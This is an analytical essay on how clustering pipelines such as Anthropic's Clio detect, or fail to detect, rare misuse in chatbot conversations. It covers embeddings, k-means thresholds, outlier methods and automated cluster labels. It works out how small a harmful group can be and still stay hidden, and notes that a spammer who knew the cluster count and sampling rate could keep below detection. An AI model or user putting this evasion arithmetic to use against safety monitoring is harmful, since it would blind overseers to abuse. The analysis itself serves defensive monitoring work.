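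If this carries over to Clio, almost any good embedding model should keep two hundred near-identical requests from a spam network together. Stalking is a harder case because one user may want a scraper, another a phone tracker and a third an address, and the embeddings of these requests are farther apart. Whether they end up in the same cluster could depend on which model the company chose.

Embedding models may disagree even about which texts are closest to each other. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2024) compared the ten passages that different models retrieved for a query and found little overlap, even between models whose embeddings looked similar overall. The test used only 25 queries per dataset, and a large collection may contain many passages that are almost equally close to the query, so a slight difference between models could change the top ten. By contrast, *What LLMs Think When You Don't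 Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found that the broad arrangement of subjects on a map stayed much the same with a different embedding model. That comparison concerned groups as broad as science or religion, so it provides little evidence about small clusters.

How much the choice of embedding model affects the final clusters depends on how a system uses the embeddings. *Sentence-Level Topic Modeling with Lexical and Contextual Evidence* (2026) replaced all-mpnet-base-v2 with a smaller model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. For one clustering method, agreement with the true categories fell by 0.19 in one setting and by at most 0.05 in the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Another method, which depends on the geometry of the whole embedding space, did worse with the smaller model than an older method that uses no embeddings.

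*A Manifold-Aware Topic Modeling Approach via Rank-Based Prototypes* (2026) found much less sensitivity to the choice of embedding model. It compared three models, including the same two, and measured purity, the share of texts that belong to the most common category in their cluster. Purity varied by at most 1.4 percentage points for one version of its method and 4.3 for the other. The paper attributes this stability to using only the order of each text's neighbours, not the exact distances. Clio uses k-means, which does rely on distances, so its clusters may not be as stable.

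The choice of embedding matters least when a language model makes the final grouping decisions. In *RAILS* (2026), embeddings only suggest possible groups for a language model to decide on, and changing the embedding model moved average scores by about one point out of 100. The choice presumably mattered even less in Microsoft's health study, where a language model grouped the summaries itself. In Clio, however, k-means alone forms the base clusters from the embeddings, so the scraper that follows one person is already grouped with the price scrapers by the time Claude arranges the clusters under broader headings.

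When the clustering method also chooses the number of clusters, changing the embedding model can change both how many clusters there are and how large they are. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) obtained 584 topics with all-mpnet-base-v2, whereas another model produced a few large topics that dominated the rest. A small group of harmful requests would be easier to overlook in the second result. Larger models do not necessarily cluster better. In *MultiClaimNet* (2025), which clustered fact-checked claims in many languages, models with fewer than a billion parameters got the best scores.

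The choice of embedding model may matter especially for new kinds of misuse. *From Outliers to Topics in Language Models* (2025) tracked news articles that initially fit no topic and measured what share later joined one. For November 2020, the share was about 65% with one embedding model and 100% with another. The same early cases could look like the start of a trend with one model and like noise with another. Clio would put the first few cases of a new scam in whichever cluster was nearest.

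A company could measure these effects on its own data by embedding one sample with several models and checking which high-concern conversations change neighbours. This would cost little. The published cost estimate for a Clio run lists only Claude fees and omits embedding.

### The two-dimensional map

Analysts can also explore Clio's results on a map where each conversation is a point. A method called UMAP makes the map by reducing each conversation's embedding from 768 numbers to two. It finds each point's nearest neighbours, 15 in Clio's case, and arranges the points on a plane so that neighbours stay together as far as possible. Tamkin and colleagues note that the map affects none of their results, since k-means works with the full embeddings. The map can still affect what an analyst decides to look at.

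A flat map can't preserve all the distances between embeddings. At most three points on a plane can be equally far from one another, compared with 769 in 768 dimensions, so a map of four equally unrelated subjects has to place some closer together than others. *Ptolemy* (2026), which uses UMAP to map data analyses, advises readers to trust closeness more than distance. Points close together are similar and points far apart are unrelated, but doubling the distance doesn't make two points twice as unrelated, and the axes have no meaning.

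Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025) report in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* that practitioners often use t-SNE and UMAP maps to study how clusters relate, although these maps often distort the distances between clusters. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found the same practice in its review of published research.

The gaps between groups can mislead too. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that t-SNE, a method related to UMAP, can produce exactly the same picture of distinct clusters from data with hardly any separation as from data with strong separation. The proof doesn't cover UMAP, but the settings for Clio's map allow points to sit on top of one another, which probably also makes a continuous spread of conversations look more like separate groups.

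Rerunning the map is not a reliable way to check its clusters. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) shows that clusters and outliers can change between runs on some datasets, while on others the map stays extremely stable even though it is fitting noise. The paper cites a genome study of US volunteers that coloured a UMAP map by self-reported race. The groups looked well defined, but this was an artefact of the method. Colouring a map of conversations by concern score could give a similarly false impression that harmful use is confined to a few clusters.

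An analyst who found a cluster of requests for former partners' addresses might look nearby on the map for related misuse. Listing the nearest clusters by cosine similarity in all 768 dimensions would be safer, because it avoids the map's distortions. But the list might still leave out the scraper that follows one person, because its embedding is far from the address requests and its cluster is even farther away.

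## How the number of clusters decides whether rare misuse gets a group of its own

The embeddings set the distances between conversations, and the number of clusters, k, determines how finely k-means divides them. With a small k, a few dozen requests for help with stalking will probably end up in a cluster with thousands of harmless requests and share its label. With a larger k, they may get their own cluster, which an analyst might notice. The mathematics of k-means gives a rough estimate of how many such requests are needed to form a separate cluster.

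### What k-means minimises

K-means tries to place k centroids so that the conversations are as close to them as possible. If **x**ᵢ is the embedding of conversation *i* and **c**ᵢ is the centroid nearest to it, the quantity to minimise is

J = Σᵢ |**x**ᵢ − **c**ᵢ|²

The algorithm alternates between reassigning the points and moving the centroids, and neither step can increase J. A point switches only to a nearer centroid, and each centroid moves to the average of its points, which is the position with the smallest total squared distance to them. The algorithm therefore always converges, but not necessarily to the best arrangement. It makes only local improvements, so the result depends on where the centroids start.

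J does not measure harm, so forty requests for explosives count as much as forty requests for soup recipes at the same distances from their centroids. In the arrangement with the lowest J, a harmful group has its own centroid only if placing one there reduces J more than placing it anywhere else would.

### When a small group gets its own centroid

Suppose a cluster contains *N* harmless conversations and a much smaller number, *m*, of harmful ones. The average positions of the two groups are a distance *d* apart. An additional centroid can either go to the harmful group or split the harmless conversations in two.

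Giving the harmful group its own centroid reduces J by *m*N/(*m* + N) × *d*², which is approximately *m* × *d*² when *m* is much smaller than N.

If N harmless conversations form a bell-shaped cloud with variance *s*² along its widest direction, the best way to split them in two is to cut through the middle, at right angles to that direction. The points on each side are on average √(2/π) × *s*, or about 0.8*s*, from the cut, so each new centroid lies that far from the middle. The split therefore reduces the total squared distance between conversations and their centroids by N × (2/π) × *s*², or about 0.64 × N × *s*².

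The small group therefore gets the centroid only if

*m* > 0.64 × N × *s*² / *d*²

With *s*² = 0.01 and *d* = 0.8, the right-hand side is N/100. A harmful group inside a cluster of 10,000 conversations therefore needs about 100 members to get its own cluster, and one inside a cluster of 1,000 needs about 10. If there are 50 harmful conversations among 10,000 harmless ones, separating them reduces J by 32, while splitting the harmless ones reduces it by 64. The extra centroid therefore produces two clusters of ordinary requests, and the harmful group stays hidden in one of them.

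Harmful requests that resemble harmless ones have to be several times as common as more distinctive misuse before k-means separates them. In the earlier two-number example, the scraper that follows one person had a squared distance of only about 0.20 from the programming centroid. With the same *s*², a cluster of 10,000 would need to contain about 320 such requests before k-means gave them their own group.

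These figures are illustrative, since the values of *s*² and *d* don't come from Clio's data. The formula assumes that clusters are perfectly bell-shaped, but real ones aren't. It also treats the harmful conversations as one compact group, but varied requests might be scattered over several clusters. And it considers only one large cluster, although an extra centroid could go anywhere in the dataset. For example, the extra centroid may go to a broad, unrelated coding cluster instead of a group of stalking requests.

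The calculation also assumes that the algorithm finds the best arrangement, which is optimistic for small groups. If the starting centroids are conversations drawn at random, the expected number that fall inside a group is the group's size divided by the average cluster size. For a group of 100 conversations and an average cluster of 10,000, that is 0.01, so about 99 runs in 100 would start with no centroid in the group. Later steps might move a centroid there, but often won't.

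A centroid that starts in a small group can also leave it. *Hearing Lips in Noise* (2023), a paper on speech recognition, describes how a minority group's centroid gradually drifts into the majority group. K-means++, a common remedy for poorly placed starting centroids, picks them one at a time and places each far from those already chosen. The Clio paper doesn't specify which starting method Anthropic uses.

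### Small groups in published tests

K-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, which researchers call the *uniform effect*. *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* (2024) illustrates this with data in which one group is much larger than the others. The centroids crowd together inside the large group.

The effect can appear even when the small groups are easy to see. *Expectation Distance-based Distributional Clustering for Noise-Robustness* (2021) generated 3,000 points on a plane in three visibly distinct groups of 2,000, 500 and 500, but k-means with k set to 3 reached an accuracy of only 0.73. Groups that large should usually pass the threshold above, so a poor starting point or the shape of the groups may have caused the low accuracy. Most misuse is far rarer than these small groups, which each made up a sixth of the data.

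Raising k, the number of clusters, can give small groups clusters of their own. In *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017), k-means failed to recover three unequal groups with k set to the true number, 3. With k = 6, it found the smaller groups correctly but split the large group into four. This fits the formula, since each piece of the large group is smaller and narrower than the whole, so splitting it again reduces the k-means error by less.

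Even with a very large number of clusters, a few points may be badly placed, depending on how the software handles tiny clusters. *Small Is Not Dead* (2026) compared two rules for deciding which small clusters to abandon and restart elsewhere, one that counts a cluster's points and one that takes their distances into account. It then measured the error for the worst-fitted 0.1% of points, where unusual cases would probably be.

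On KDD Cup 99, a standard dataset of network connections, raising k from 256 to 4,096 reduced this error by about 40% under the counting rule and 77% under the distance rule. At the largest k, the counting rule's error was almost six times the distance rule's. On census data, the two rules gave nearly the same result. A company that wants k-means to pick up rare misuse should therefore check which rule it uses as well as k, although none of the paper's datasets consisted of chatbot conversations.

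### The values of k that analysts use

Anthropic adjusts k to the size of the dataset but doesn't disclose the values. Tamkin and colleagues explain that someone could use them to work out how much coordinated activity Clio would probably fail to separate into its own cluster. The formula suggests this concern is reasonable. A spammer who knew the threshold was about 100 conversations, and that Anthropic sampled one conversation in a hundred, could send nearly 10,000 requests and expect to stay below it. But the secrecy also prevents outside researchers from estimating what Clio misses.

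Tamkin and colleagues assumed 100 conversations per cluster to estimate the cost of a run, though Anthropic may use a different figure in practice. Google's researchers built a simplified copy of Clio to compare with their own system, and *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports that they chose k so that clusters averaged about 150 conversations.

The clusters in published research can be much coarser. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by the Stanford team in Anthropic's pilot that year, covered 249,834 conversations in 185 clusters of user requests, or about 1,350 per cluster. *TraceDance* (2026), which followed Clio's method to study coding and other agents, divided 20,000 sessions into 20 clusters by subject, and separately into 20 by type of task. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) used 10 clusters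 for 2,000 records.

The table applies the formula to these cases, again with *s*² = 0.01 and *d* = 0.8. The last column gives the share of the whole sample that a harmful group would have to make up, which is 1/(100 × k).

| Analysis | Sample | Clusters | Average size | Group needed | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clio cost estimate, Tamkin and colleagues | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
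| Shao and colleagues | 249,834 | 185 | 1,350 | 14 | 1 in 18,500 |
| *TraceDance* | 20,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 2,000 |
| *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* | 2,000 | 10 | 200 | 2 | 1 in 1,000 |

The lowest thresholds are only rough, because a bell curve is a poor model of 100 points in 768 dimensions. The thresholds for the coarsest analyses are probably too low, because twenty clusters have to cover everything people do with an agent and each one would be broader than the formula assumes. The Stanford figure is only a guide to k, since Anthropic merges some clusters that are too small to release. Anthropic's safety runs may also use a quite different k.

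The last column also shows that a larger sample doesn't help by itself. If k stays at 185, a sample of 2.5 million conversations contains ten times as many harmful ones, but its clusters are also ten times as large, so the required share remains 1 in 18,500. The analyst has to raise k along with the sample size.

### The cost of many clusters

Increasing k, the number of clusters, costs little in fees. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that labelling 1,000 clusters costs $3.75, so labelling 10,000 would cost less than $40. The limit is how much analysts can read. If each cluster has a name and a two-sentence description totalling 50 words, 10,000 clusters produce half a million words, which would take about 33 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Analysts can read less by starting with the clusters that have the highest average concern scores, but this works only for harms that the score picks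 up.

A large k also splits one behaviour into several clusters. Suppose 60 sampled conversations are about secretly tracking a partner. With a moderate k, they might form one cluster. A larger k could divide them into 25 about phones, 20 about cars and 15 about social media accounts. Each label would be more specific, but an analyst who found only one of the three clusters could underestimate the problem. In a research run, the smallest cluster might fall below the minimum size and not appear.

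Anthropic warns that a single cluster can combine several distinct behaviours when the topics are small. The number of clusters, k, may therefore be too small to separate rare topics even when it is so large that it splits common ones into near-duplicates.

Analysts could get around this by clustering the same summaries several times with different values of k. Summarising accounts for about 92% of the published cost estimate and is done only once. Another clustering into 1,000 groups would add about $4 in fees. A set of requests that separates from its neighbours as k rises, and then stays together, would deserve a closer look. Analysts would have more labels to read, though, and would need a way to match clusters between runs.

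### Different clusters from the same conversations

According to Anthropic, two runs of Clio on the same data will produce different clusterings. The models that write the summaries and name the clusters generate text partly at random, and k-means usually starts from random positions. A group near the threshold may therefore get its own cluster in one run but not in another.

Findings differ on how much clusters change when the clustering is repeated. *TriTopic* (2026) reports that standard topic-clustering tools often reach an adjusted Rand index of only about 0.72 between runs. This index measures how far two groupings agree on which items belong together, with 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance. *Moving Past Single Metrics* (2025) concludes that its clusters were relatively robust. It reclustered short texts 100 times with new random starts, and did the same with a fifth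 of the data or a fifth of the embedding dimensions missing. Agreement with the original clusters barely changed once there were more than about ten clusters.

*JE-IRT* (2025) likewise found consistent scores over ten random starts when it grouped exam questions, even though the clusters had no sharp boundaries.

These results may not hold for rare misuse, because the scores describe a whole dataset. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, 50 harmful ones make up only 0.02%, so they could move to a different cluster in every run with almost no effect on the score.

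*Agentic Clustering* (2026) gives some reason to expect that the grouping of unusual texts varies most between runs. It tests a method that uses language models to propose and refine groups, with three runs on each dataset. On one set of user requests, the number of clusters averaged 166, with a standard deviation of 13. The adjusted Rand index against the true categories averaged 0.89, with a standard deviation of 0.01, for requests that belonged to a known category. When requests that fitted no category were included, the average was 0.60 and the standard deviation 0.23. The score with those requests included also depends on whether the method correctly set them aside, but that is much the same problem as recognising an unfamiliar kind of misuse.

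Comparing cluster sizes over time is risky because separate runs can group similar conversations differently. Suppose a March run puts 400 fraudulent invoice requests in one cluster, and an April run splits another 400 into clusters of 250 and 150. An analyst who matched the larger April cluster to the March one would report a 38% fall, even though the number of requests hadn't changed. Small clusters are affected most, because 30 reassigned conversations would add 1% to a cluster of 3,000 but 60% to a cluster of 50.

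Fixed categories reduce this problem considerably. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 analyse the same 1,000 pieces of customer feedback ten times for each of three questions, such as what the main complaints were. They measured "theme churn", which is 0 if two answers contain the same themes and 1 if they share none. For two lists of five themes, a churn of 0.8 means only one theme matches.

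Average churn was 0.77 when the model grouped the feedback from scratch each time. It fell to 0.10 when the system used stored themes with each piece of feedback already assigned to them, and the counts for matching themes were then identical between runs. This test didn't use k-means, so it can't show how unstable Clio is, but it supports Anthropic's advice to measure prevalence with fixed classifiers.

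An analyst who wants to keep using clusters could save the centroids from one month and assign later conversations to them. Cluster sizes would then be comparable from month to month, as long as the summaries kept the same style. But conversations involving a new type of fraud would be assigned to the nearest old cluster, so the company would still need to cluster the new conversations from scratch to discover it.

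Repeatable clusters aren't necessarily correct. *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) tested a different method, which models topics as patterns of words, on artificial texts with known topics. Over 50 runs, the topics the method found generally resembled one another more than they resembled the true ones. A clustering system could likewise miss the same group of harmful uses every time by placing it in the same harmless cluster.

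### Leaving outliers unclustered

K-means assigns every conversation to a cluster. HDBSCAN, a widely used alternative, forms clusters only where points are densely packed and marks the rest as noise. The analyst sets a minimum cluster size, and the algorithm determines the number of clusters from the data.

The method begins by giving each point a *core distance*, the distance to, say, its fifth-nearest neighbour. It then redefines the distance between two points **a** and **b** as the largest of three numbers:

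max{|**a** − **b**|, core(**a**), core(**b**)}

An isolated point has a large core distance, so HDBSCAN treats it as far from every other point. The algorithm links points that are close by this measure and keeps the groups that persist over a wide range of density thresholds.

In principle this suits small, coordinated misuse. Fifteen almost identical requests could form a cluster whether 1,000 or 100,000 ordinary conversations surrounded them, because the size of the neighbouring group doesn't affect the result as it does in k-means. In *SemEnrich* (2026), HDBSCAN produced 3,216 clusters from 184,535 sentences in radiology reports, with a median size of 11 and a minimum of 5, but it excluded 64% of the sentences as noise. K-means with 5,000 clusters assigned every sentence, and its median cluster had 31 members.

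HDBSCAN has done worse in other tests. In *Triples and Knowledge-Infused Embeddings for Clustering and Classification of Scientific Documents* (2026), it found only three to five clusters and marked between 4% and 74% of the documents as noise, depending on how they were represented. K-means matched the true categories far better. The paper suggests that the embeddings may form a continuous space without gaps in density, which is also how Tamkin and colleagues describe conversations. In the *German Text Embedding Clustering Benchmark* (2024), HDBSCAN came last on five of six datasets and sometimes marked more than 30% of the texts as noise.

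Not all density-based methods keep small groups separate. Standard mean-shift tends to put everything into one cluster when a single group dominates, according to *Stochastic Mean-Shift Clustering* (2025).

These failures matter less if the aim is to find misuse rather than reproduce a library's categories, as long as harmful conversations stand out. But analysts often choose settings that make them less likely to. *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic* (2025) chose HDBSCAN for chatbot conversations because k-means forced some into clusters where they didn't belong. It then set the minimum cluster size well above the default to get broad topics, which would label most small groups as noise.

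How noise points are handled matters just as much. *Unsupervised Document and Template Clustering using Multimodal Embeddings* (2025) assigns each noise point to a cluster based on its nearest neighbours, so none remains unlabelled. For a safety team, this would put unusual conversations back among ordinary ones. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) tuned HDBSCAN until only 4.9% of its items were outliers, then kept those as a separate group and had a model summarise them.

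Grouping the outliers together is better than discarding them, but 4.9% of 250,000 conversations is over 12,000, and most would be harmless oddities. A safety team would learn little about any particular harm from one summary of the whole group. Ranking the outliers by concern score and examining the highest would be more useful.

A system that groups conversations without embeddings can still fail to separate rare misuse. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's Calliope system, in which a language model writes a summary and a few keywords for each conversation. The model then proposes topics from a list of the most common keywords, and each conversation is assigned to one of them. A keyword that appears in only a few conversations may not make the list. Conversations that fit no topic are grouped together and processed again, and a rare keyword has less competition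 in this smaller group. But if the model finds even a loose fit, such as "programming" for a scraper that tracks one person, it assigns the conversation to that topic instead of leaving it for the second round.

### Searching for rare cases directly

*Anomaly detection* scores each text for how unusual it is, without clustering. A typical system embeds the texts and measures how far each is from its neighbours or from the bulk of the data. In principle it can find a single case, whereas Tamkin and colleagues consider Clio unsuited to finding one instance of extreme misuse.

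*TAD-Bench* (2025) tests such systems on spam, fake news and offensive language. *Text-ADBench* (2025) covers more embedding models and detectors, and found that past results can predict fairly well how a detector will perform on a new dataset. This could help a company choose a detector without trying them all.

The main difficulty is that most unusual conversations are harmless. A request for a sonnet about drainage law may be farther from its neighbours than a request for a phishing email. Distances are also not very informative. If the embeddings in a cluster have length 1 and an average cosine similarity of 0.5, a typical member is about 0.7 from the centroid, so a harmful conversation at 0.8 would hardly stand out.

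Anomaly detection can also work inside clusters. *LeakSealer* (2025), a system for detecting attacks on language models, groups past queries and responses, then selects both typical members and outliers from each group for further analysis. A safety team could check large, mundane clusters the same way for a harmful minority not reflected in the label. It would still miss harmful requests in the middle of the cluster, because their embeddings aren't unusual.

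*Rare-category detection* starts from a few known examples and looks for more. *Rare geometries* (2019) got reasonable results on several small datasets with only 8 to 10 labelled examples of the rare class. A looser threshold found more of the rare cases but also flagged more ordinary ones. *Background Splitting* (2020) looked for rare categories of images against a large and varied background, where standard methods did poorly. It trained the model to recognise rare categories and some more common ones together, which raised average precision by more than 42 percentage points in extreme cases.

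Neither result comes from chatbot conversations, but they suggest that once investigators have confirmed about ten examples of a new scam, using them in a targeted search works better than using them in another round of clustering. The search doesn't depend on the number of clusters, and it can cover far more traffic than a clustered sample.

### Rare misuse and new misuse

Clustering is meant to find misuse that nobody predicted, but how new misuse is doesn't determine how rare it is. K-means groups requests by similarity, whether or not anyone has seen the pattern before. If thousands of accounts start using an unfamiliar invoice scam and their requests resemble each other, the scam can form a cluster on its first day. Open clustering has a clear advantage here over classifiers, which might file the requests under bookkeeping.

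Even a well-known type of misuse can be too rare to get its own cluster. Requests for help making a nerve agent are an obvious danger, but three of them in a sample of a million would almost certainly be grouped into a broader chemistry cluster. A classifier works better here because the company knows what to look for and can check every conversation.

Misuse that is both new and rare is the hardest to find, because there is no category for it and there are too few cases to form a cluster. *Active Data Discovery* (2022) describes the same problem in machine learning, where rare classes are missing from the labelled examples and nobody knows whether the unlabelled data contains them. An anomaly detector may flag such a case, but someone has to recognise why it matters.

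Some new misuse will grow until k-means can separate it. Suppose a scam appears in three sampled conversations in its first month and doubles every month. It would appear in twelve in the third month, which is above the illustrative threshold of ten, so it could then get its own cluster. That delay may be acceptable for search-engine spam, but not for an attempt to build a weapon, which may never involve more than one person.

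A company could lower the threshold by clustering only the conversations with high concern scores. If these made up 2% of a million conversations, 100 clusters would average 200 members each, and the formula would put the threshold at about two instead of 100. The score measures how harmful a conversation seems overall, so it can pick up some kinds of misuse that have no category of their own. But this filter would exclude the scraper that follows one person if the request looked like ordinary programming, and changing the number of clusters would not recover it.

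## How automated labels and hierarchies present harm

When k-means groups a few stalking requests with requests for ordinary web scrapers, an analyst in a research run will learn about the stalking requests only if the labelling model mentions them in the cluster's name or description. Labels can also make harmless conversations sound dangerous.

### How the model writes a label

For each cluster, the labelling model receives 50 summaries drawn at random from the cluster and the 50 summaries closest to its centroid that k-means assigned to other clusters. The model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024) never receives the conversations themselves. It uses the summaries to write a two-sentence description of the cluster and then a name of at most ten words.

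The prompt published by Tamkin and colleagues instructs the model to give each cluster a specific name that is also "reflective of most of the statements (rather than reflecting only one or two)". Like the prompt for summaries, it tells the model to assume neither good nor bad faith and to be specific about harm. One of its examples of a good name is "Generate blog spam for gambling websites".

The outside summaries help the model choose a name that sets the cluster apart. Without them, it might call a dozen neighbouring clusters "Help with Python code". *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), a study of chatbot leaderboards, used a prompt similar to Anthropic's to label groups of user requests, with examples from inside and outside each group and the same ten-word limit.

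The comparison could obscure misuse if k-means has split one kind of it between two neighbouring clusters. If both clusters contain fake demands for payment, for example, many of the outside summaries for each will probably come from the other. The model then has to tell two batches of the same fraud apart, so it may name them after a minor difference, such as letters in one and text messages in the other, and could leave the word "fraud" out of both names.

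### A harmful minority among 50 summaries

If a share *s* of a large cluster is harmful, the chance that none of the 50 sampled summaries describes a harmful conversation is (1 − *s*)^50. The table also shows the chance that at most two do, since the model is prompted not to base the cluster's name on one or two statements.

| Harmful share of cluster | Expected number in the sample | Chance of none | Chance of two or fewer |
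|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 61% | 99% |
| 2% | 1 | 36% | 92% |
| 5% | 2.5 | 8% | 54% |
| 10% | 5 | 0.5% | 11% |

In a cluster of 10,000 conversations, a 5% minority is 500 conversations, but more than half the time the sample given to the model would include no more than two of them. Even if it included five, a name that fits most of the cluster would leave them out. The two-sentence description can include more detail, but it is also meant to summarise the whole group.

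The sample is less likely to miss harmful conversations in a small cluster. In a cluster of 100, it covers half the conversations, so if five are harmful, the chance of missing all five is about 3%.

At 100 tokens per summary and the 2024 price of $3 per million tokens, the labelling model could read every summary in a run of 100,000 conversations for about $30. Reading them all would solve the sampling problem, but each cluster's name would still describe the majority of its conversations. A company could also have the model separately list any harmful requests that the name doesn't cover.

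Another option is to sample texts that differ from each other. *TopicMerge* (Raffel, Chen and colleagues, 2026) labels each cluster from a fixed number of texts, such as 32, picking each one to be as far as possible from those already chosen. This favours an unusual request over another typical one. It would probably do little to surface the scraper that follows one person, because that request's embedding is close to those of other scraper requests. *TopicMerge* also prompts the model for themes the texts share, so a harmful outlier in the sample might still not affect the label.

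An unrepresentative sample can also make labels vaguer. In *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents*, Murray, Ni and colleagues (2025) had a model label clusters of research papers. More of its labels were too vague when it received only the titles of the three most prominent papers than when it also received key terms from the whole cluster. In one cancer cluster, the prominent titles contained none of the heart-related terms common in the other papers. Adding key terms to Clio's prompt might also help, but the terms used by a 1% minority would rarely make a list of the top twelve.

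### Labels that sound worse than the conversations

Anthropic's 2026 guidance for outside researchers warns that cluster descriptions sometimes "assume the worst". They may present legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice", agreement with the user as "uncritical sycophancy", and a correct answer that Claude gives without hedging as "overconfidence".

According to the guidance, labels exaggerate harm both because of the prompts and because Claude tends to find a problem when asked to describe harms. The guidance quotes an instruction that clusters clearly describing harmful behaviour are "slightly preferred", but in the 2024 prompts this instruction appears only in two of the steps that build the hierarchy. The prompt for naming base clusters calls for specific descriptions of harm but includes no such preference. Anthropic describes its current prompts as substantially the same, so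 exaggeration in the base labels probably comes more from Claude's tendency and from the facet questions, some of which require Claude to name a problem in every conversation.

Anthropic presents this bias as useful for finding real harms, although it produces more false alarms. That seems reasonable for a safety team, whose authorised staff can open the conversations and dismiss false alarms. Outside researchers can't open them, so they can't tell whether the label "uncritical sycophancy" means that Claude encouraged a delusion or agreed with a true statement.

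### Both errors in the same run

The harmful share of a cluster largely determines which error is more likely. In a cluster of 1,000 conversations, for example, 20 users might want to forge a court document while the rest want help with ordinary legal letters. The sample would contain one forgery on average, so the model would probably choose a name like "Draft and revise legal documents".

In the other cluster, 300 people ask how to hide money from a spouse during a divorce, and 700 ask ordinary questions about dividing property. About 15 of the 50 summaries concern hidden money. The model is supposed to choose a name that fits most of the cluster, but it also has instructions to be specific about harm, so it might choose "Conceal assets during divorce proceedings".

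Someone who took these names literally would count no forgeries and 1,000 attempts to hide assets, when the true numbers are 20 and 300. Outside researchers could easily make this mistake, because Anthropic gives them only the final categories and the percentage of conversations in each.

None of the published tests measures how large a harmful minority must be to change a cluster's label. A company could measure this fairly easily by adding known harmful summaries to ordinary clusters, at shares from 1% to 50%, and recording the share at which the label changes.

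### What the manual checks covered

Tamkin and colleagues had people review 5,904 cluster assignments in 183 clusters, 100 from random Claude.ai conversations and 83 from conversations that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged. The reviewers judged the titles accurate for 99% of the random clusters and 96% of the flagged ones, or about one inaccurate title in the first group and three in the second.

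The most common fault in the flagged group was a title that was too general about the type of harm. For example, "Assist with deceptive activities" would alert a safety team, but the team wouldn't know whether to look for fake invoices or fake dating profiles.

On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. Many of these errors were subtle, such as placing a request for stock analysis in a cluster about business case studies. At that rate, a study of 250,000 conversations would misplace about 7,500. That matters little for a broad picture of usage, but the misplaced conversations could easily include every case of a rare harm.

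These results are good, but they mostly concern the easier case, where harm is a cluster's main subject. The model can usually name the harm there, but the flagged clusters contained only flagged conversations, so they don't test whether it mentions a harmful minority in an ordinary cluster. A title like "Write web scrapers" would count as accurate even if 1% of the users were stalkers. The reviewers checked about 32 conversations per cluster, and a random sample of that size would miss a 1% minority 72% of the time.

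These checks, like those of the summaries, covered only the topics of conversations. All three of Anthropic's examples of exaggeration concern Claude's behaviour, so the high accuracy of the topic labels doesn't contradict the warning that labels can "assume the worst".

### Other tests of topic labels

Research on other kinds of text also suggests that language models usually name the main subject of a group well. In a test by Murray and colleagues, people read the names of journals and papers from a cluster and picked its label from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They chose correctly for 78% of clusters in plant biology and 90% in artificial intelligence, with two other fields in between. The wrong options were labels of randomly chosen clusters from the same field, which made the test easier than if they had come from similar clusters. Some errors may have been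 the readers' mistakes rather than the result of poor labels, since two people who took the plant biology test agreed on only 76% of the answers.

Plain lists of key terms, which are much harder to read, did better in two of the four fields and slightly better in a third. Readers reported matching individual words instead of working out the topic. This suggests an analyst could benefit from having both a fluent name and a list of terms, since the name can omit a technical term that would reveal a harm.

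*Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* (2026) had people check model-assigned themes against social media posts, and the reviewers agreed with about 90% of the themes on Bluesky. The choice of model may matter more for summaries than for labels. *A document processing pipeline for the construction of a dataset* (2025) compared the labels and summaries that three models wrote for groups of Italian Supreme Court rulings with those of a legal expert. The models' labels were similarly accurate, but Claude and GPT wrote clearly better summaries than Llama 3.1, whose were often generic.

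An automated label can be accurate but too broad to be informative. *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help* (Li, Calvo-Bartolomé et al., 2025) reports a study in which 120 people answered questions about a collection of texts before and after exploring it with one of several tools. Participants found topics written by language models easier to read than lists of keywords, but the topics were often too broad. For 2,000 invented science-fiction stories based on 16 themes, a tool called TopicGPT produced one main topic, "Science and Technology", and three subtopics. In a collection of US bills, another tool put a proposal related to health services under "Environmental Efforts".

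Some participants copied the topic descriptions into their answers word for word, including 13% of those who used TopicGPT. An analyst who copied descriptions into a safety report would also copy any errors in them.

Answers were better when people could approve or rewrite the model's suggested topics. They accepted 93% of the suggestions for the bills but only 62% for the stories. Human review therefore seems most valuable for unfamiliar material, which for a safety team would include new kinds of misuse. The study used older models, and current ones would probably write more specific labels, but even a much better model can't name a harm that is missing from its 50 summaries.

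### How Clio builds the hierarchy

Once the base clusters have names, Clio groups them under headings in five steps:

1. It embeds each cluster's name and description, then uses k-means to form neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters. The descriptions of all the clusters together might not fit into the model's input.
2. For each neighbourhood, the model reads the names and descriptions of its clusters and of some just outside it, and proposes broader headings.
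3. The model merges similar headings from different neighbourhoods.
4. It assigns each cluster to the heading that fits best. It must choose one, even if several would do.
5. It renames each heading to match the clusters now under it.

Clio then treats the headings as clusters and repeats the process until there are few enough at the top. For a hierarchy with *L* levels, the target ratio between the number of headings at one level and the number of clusters directly below is

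(*n*_top / *n*_base)^(1/(*L* − 1))

With 1,000 base clusters, 10 top headings and three levels, the ratio of each level's size to the one below it is (10/1,000)^(1/2), or one in ten. The middle level therefore has about 100 headings, and each top heading covers 100 base clusters on average.

### A harmful cluster under a bland heading

Suppose k is large enough for conversations about scrapers that follow one person to form their own cluster, and the model accurately names it "Write scripts to monitor one person's social media posts". Because the name is about writing scripts, k-means will probably place the cluster in a neighbourhood of programming clusters. At ten clusters per heading, a neighbourhood of 40 clusters would get about four headings, perhaps on web scraping, databases, software testing and app design.

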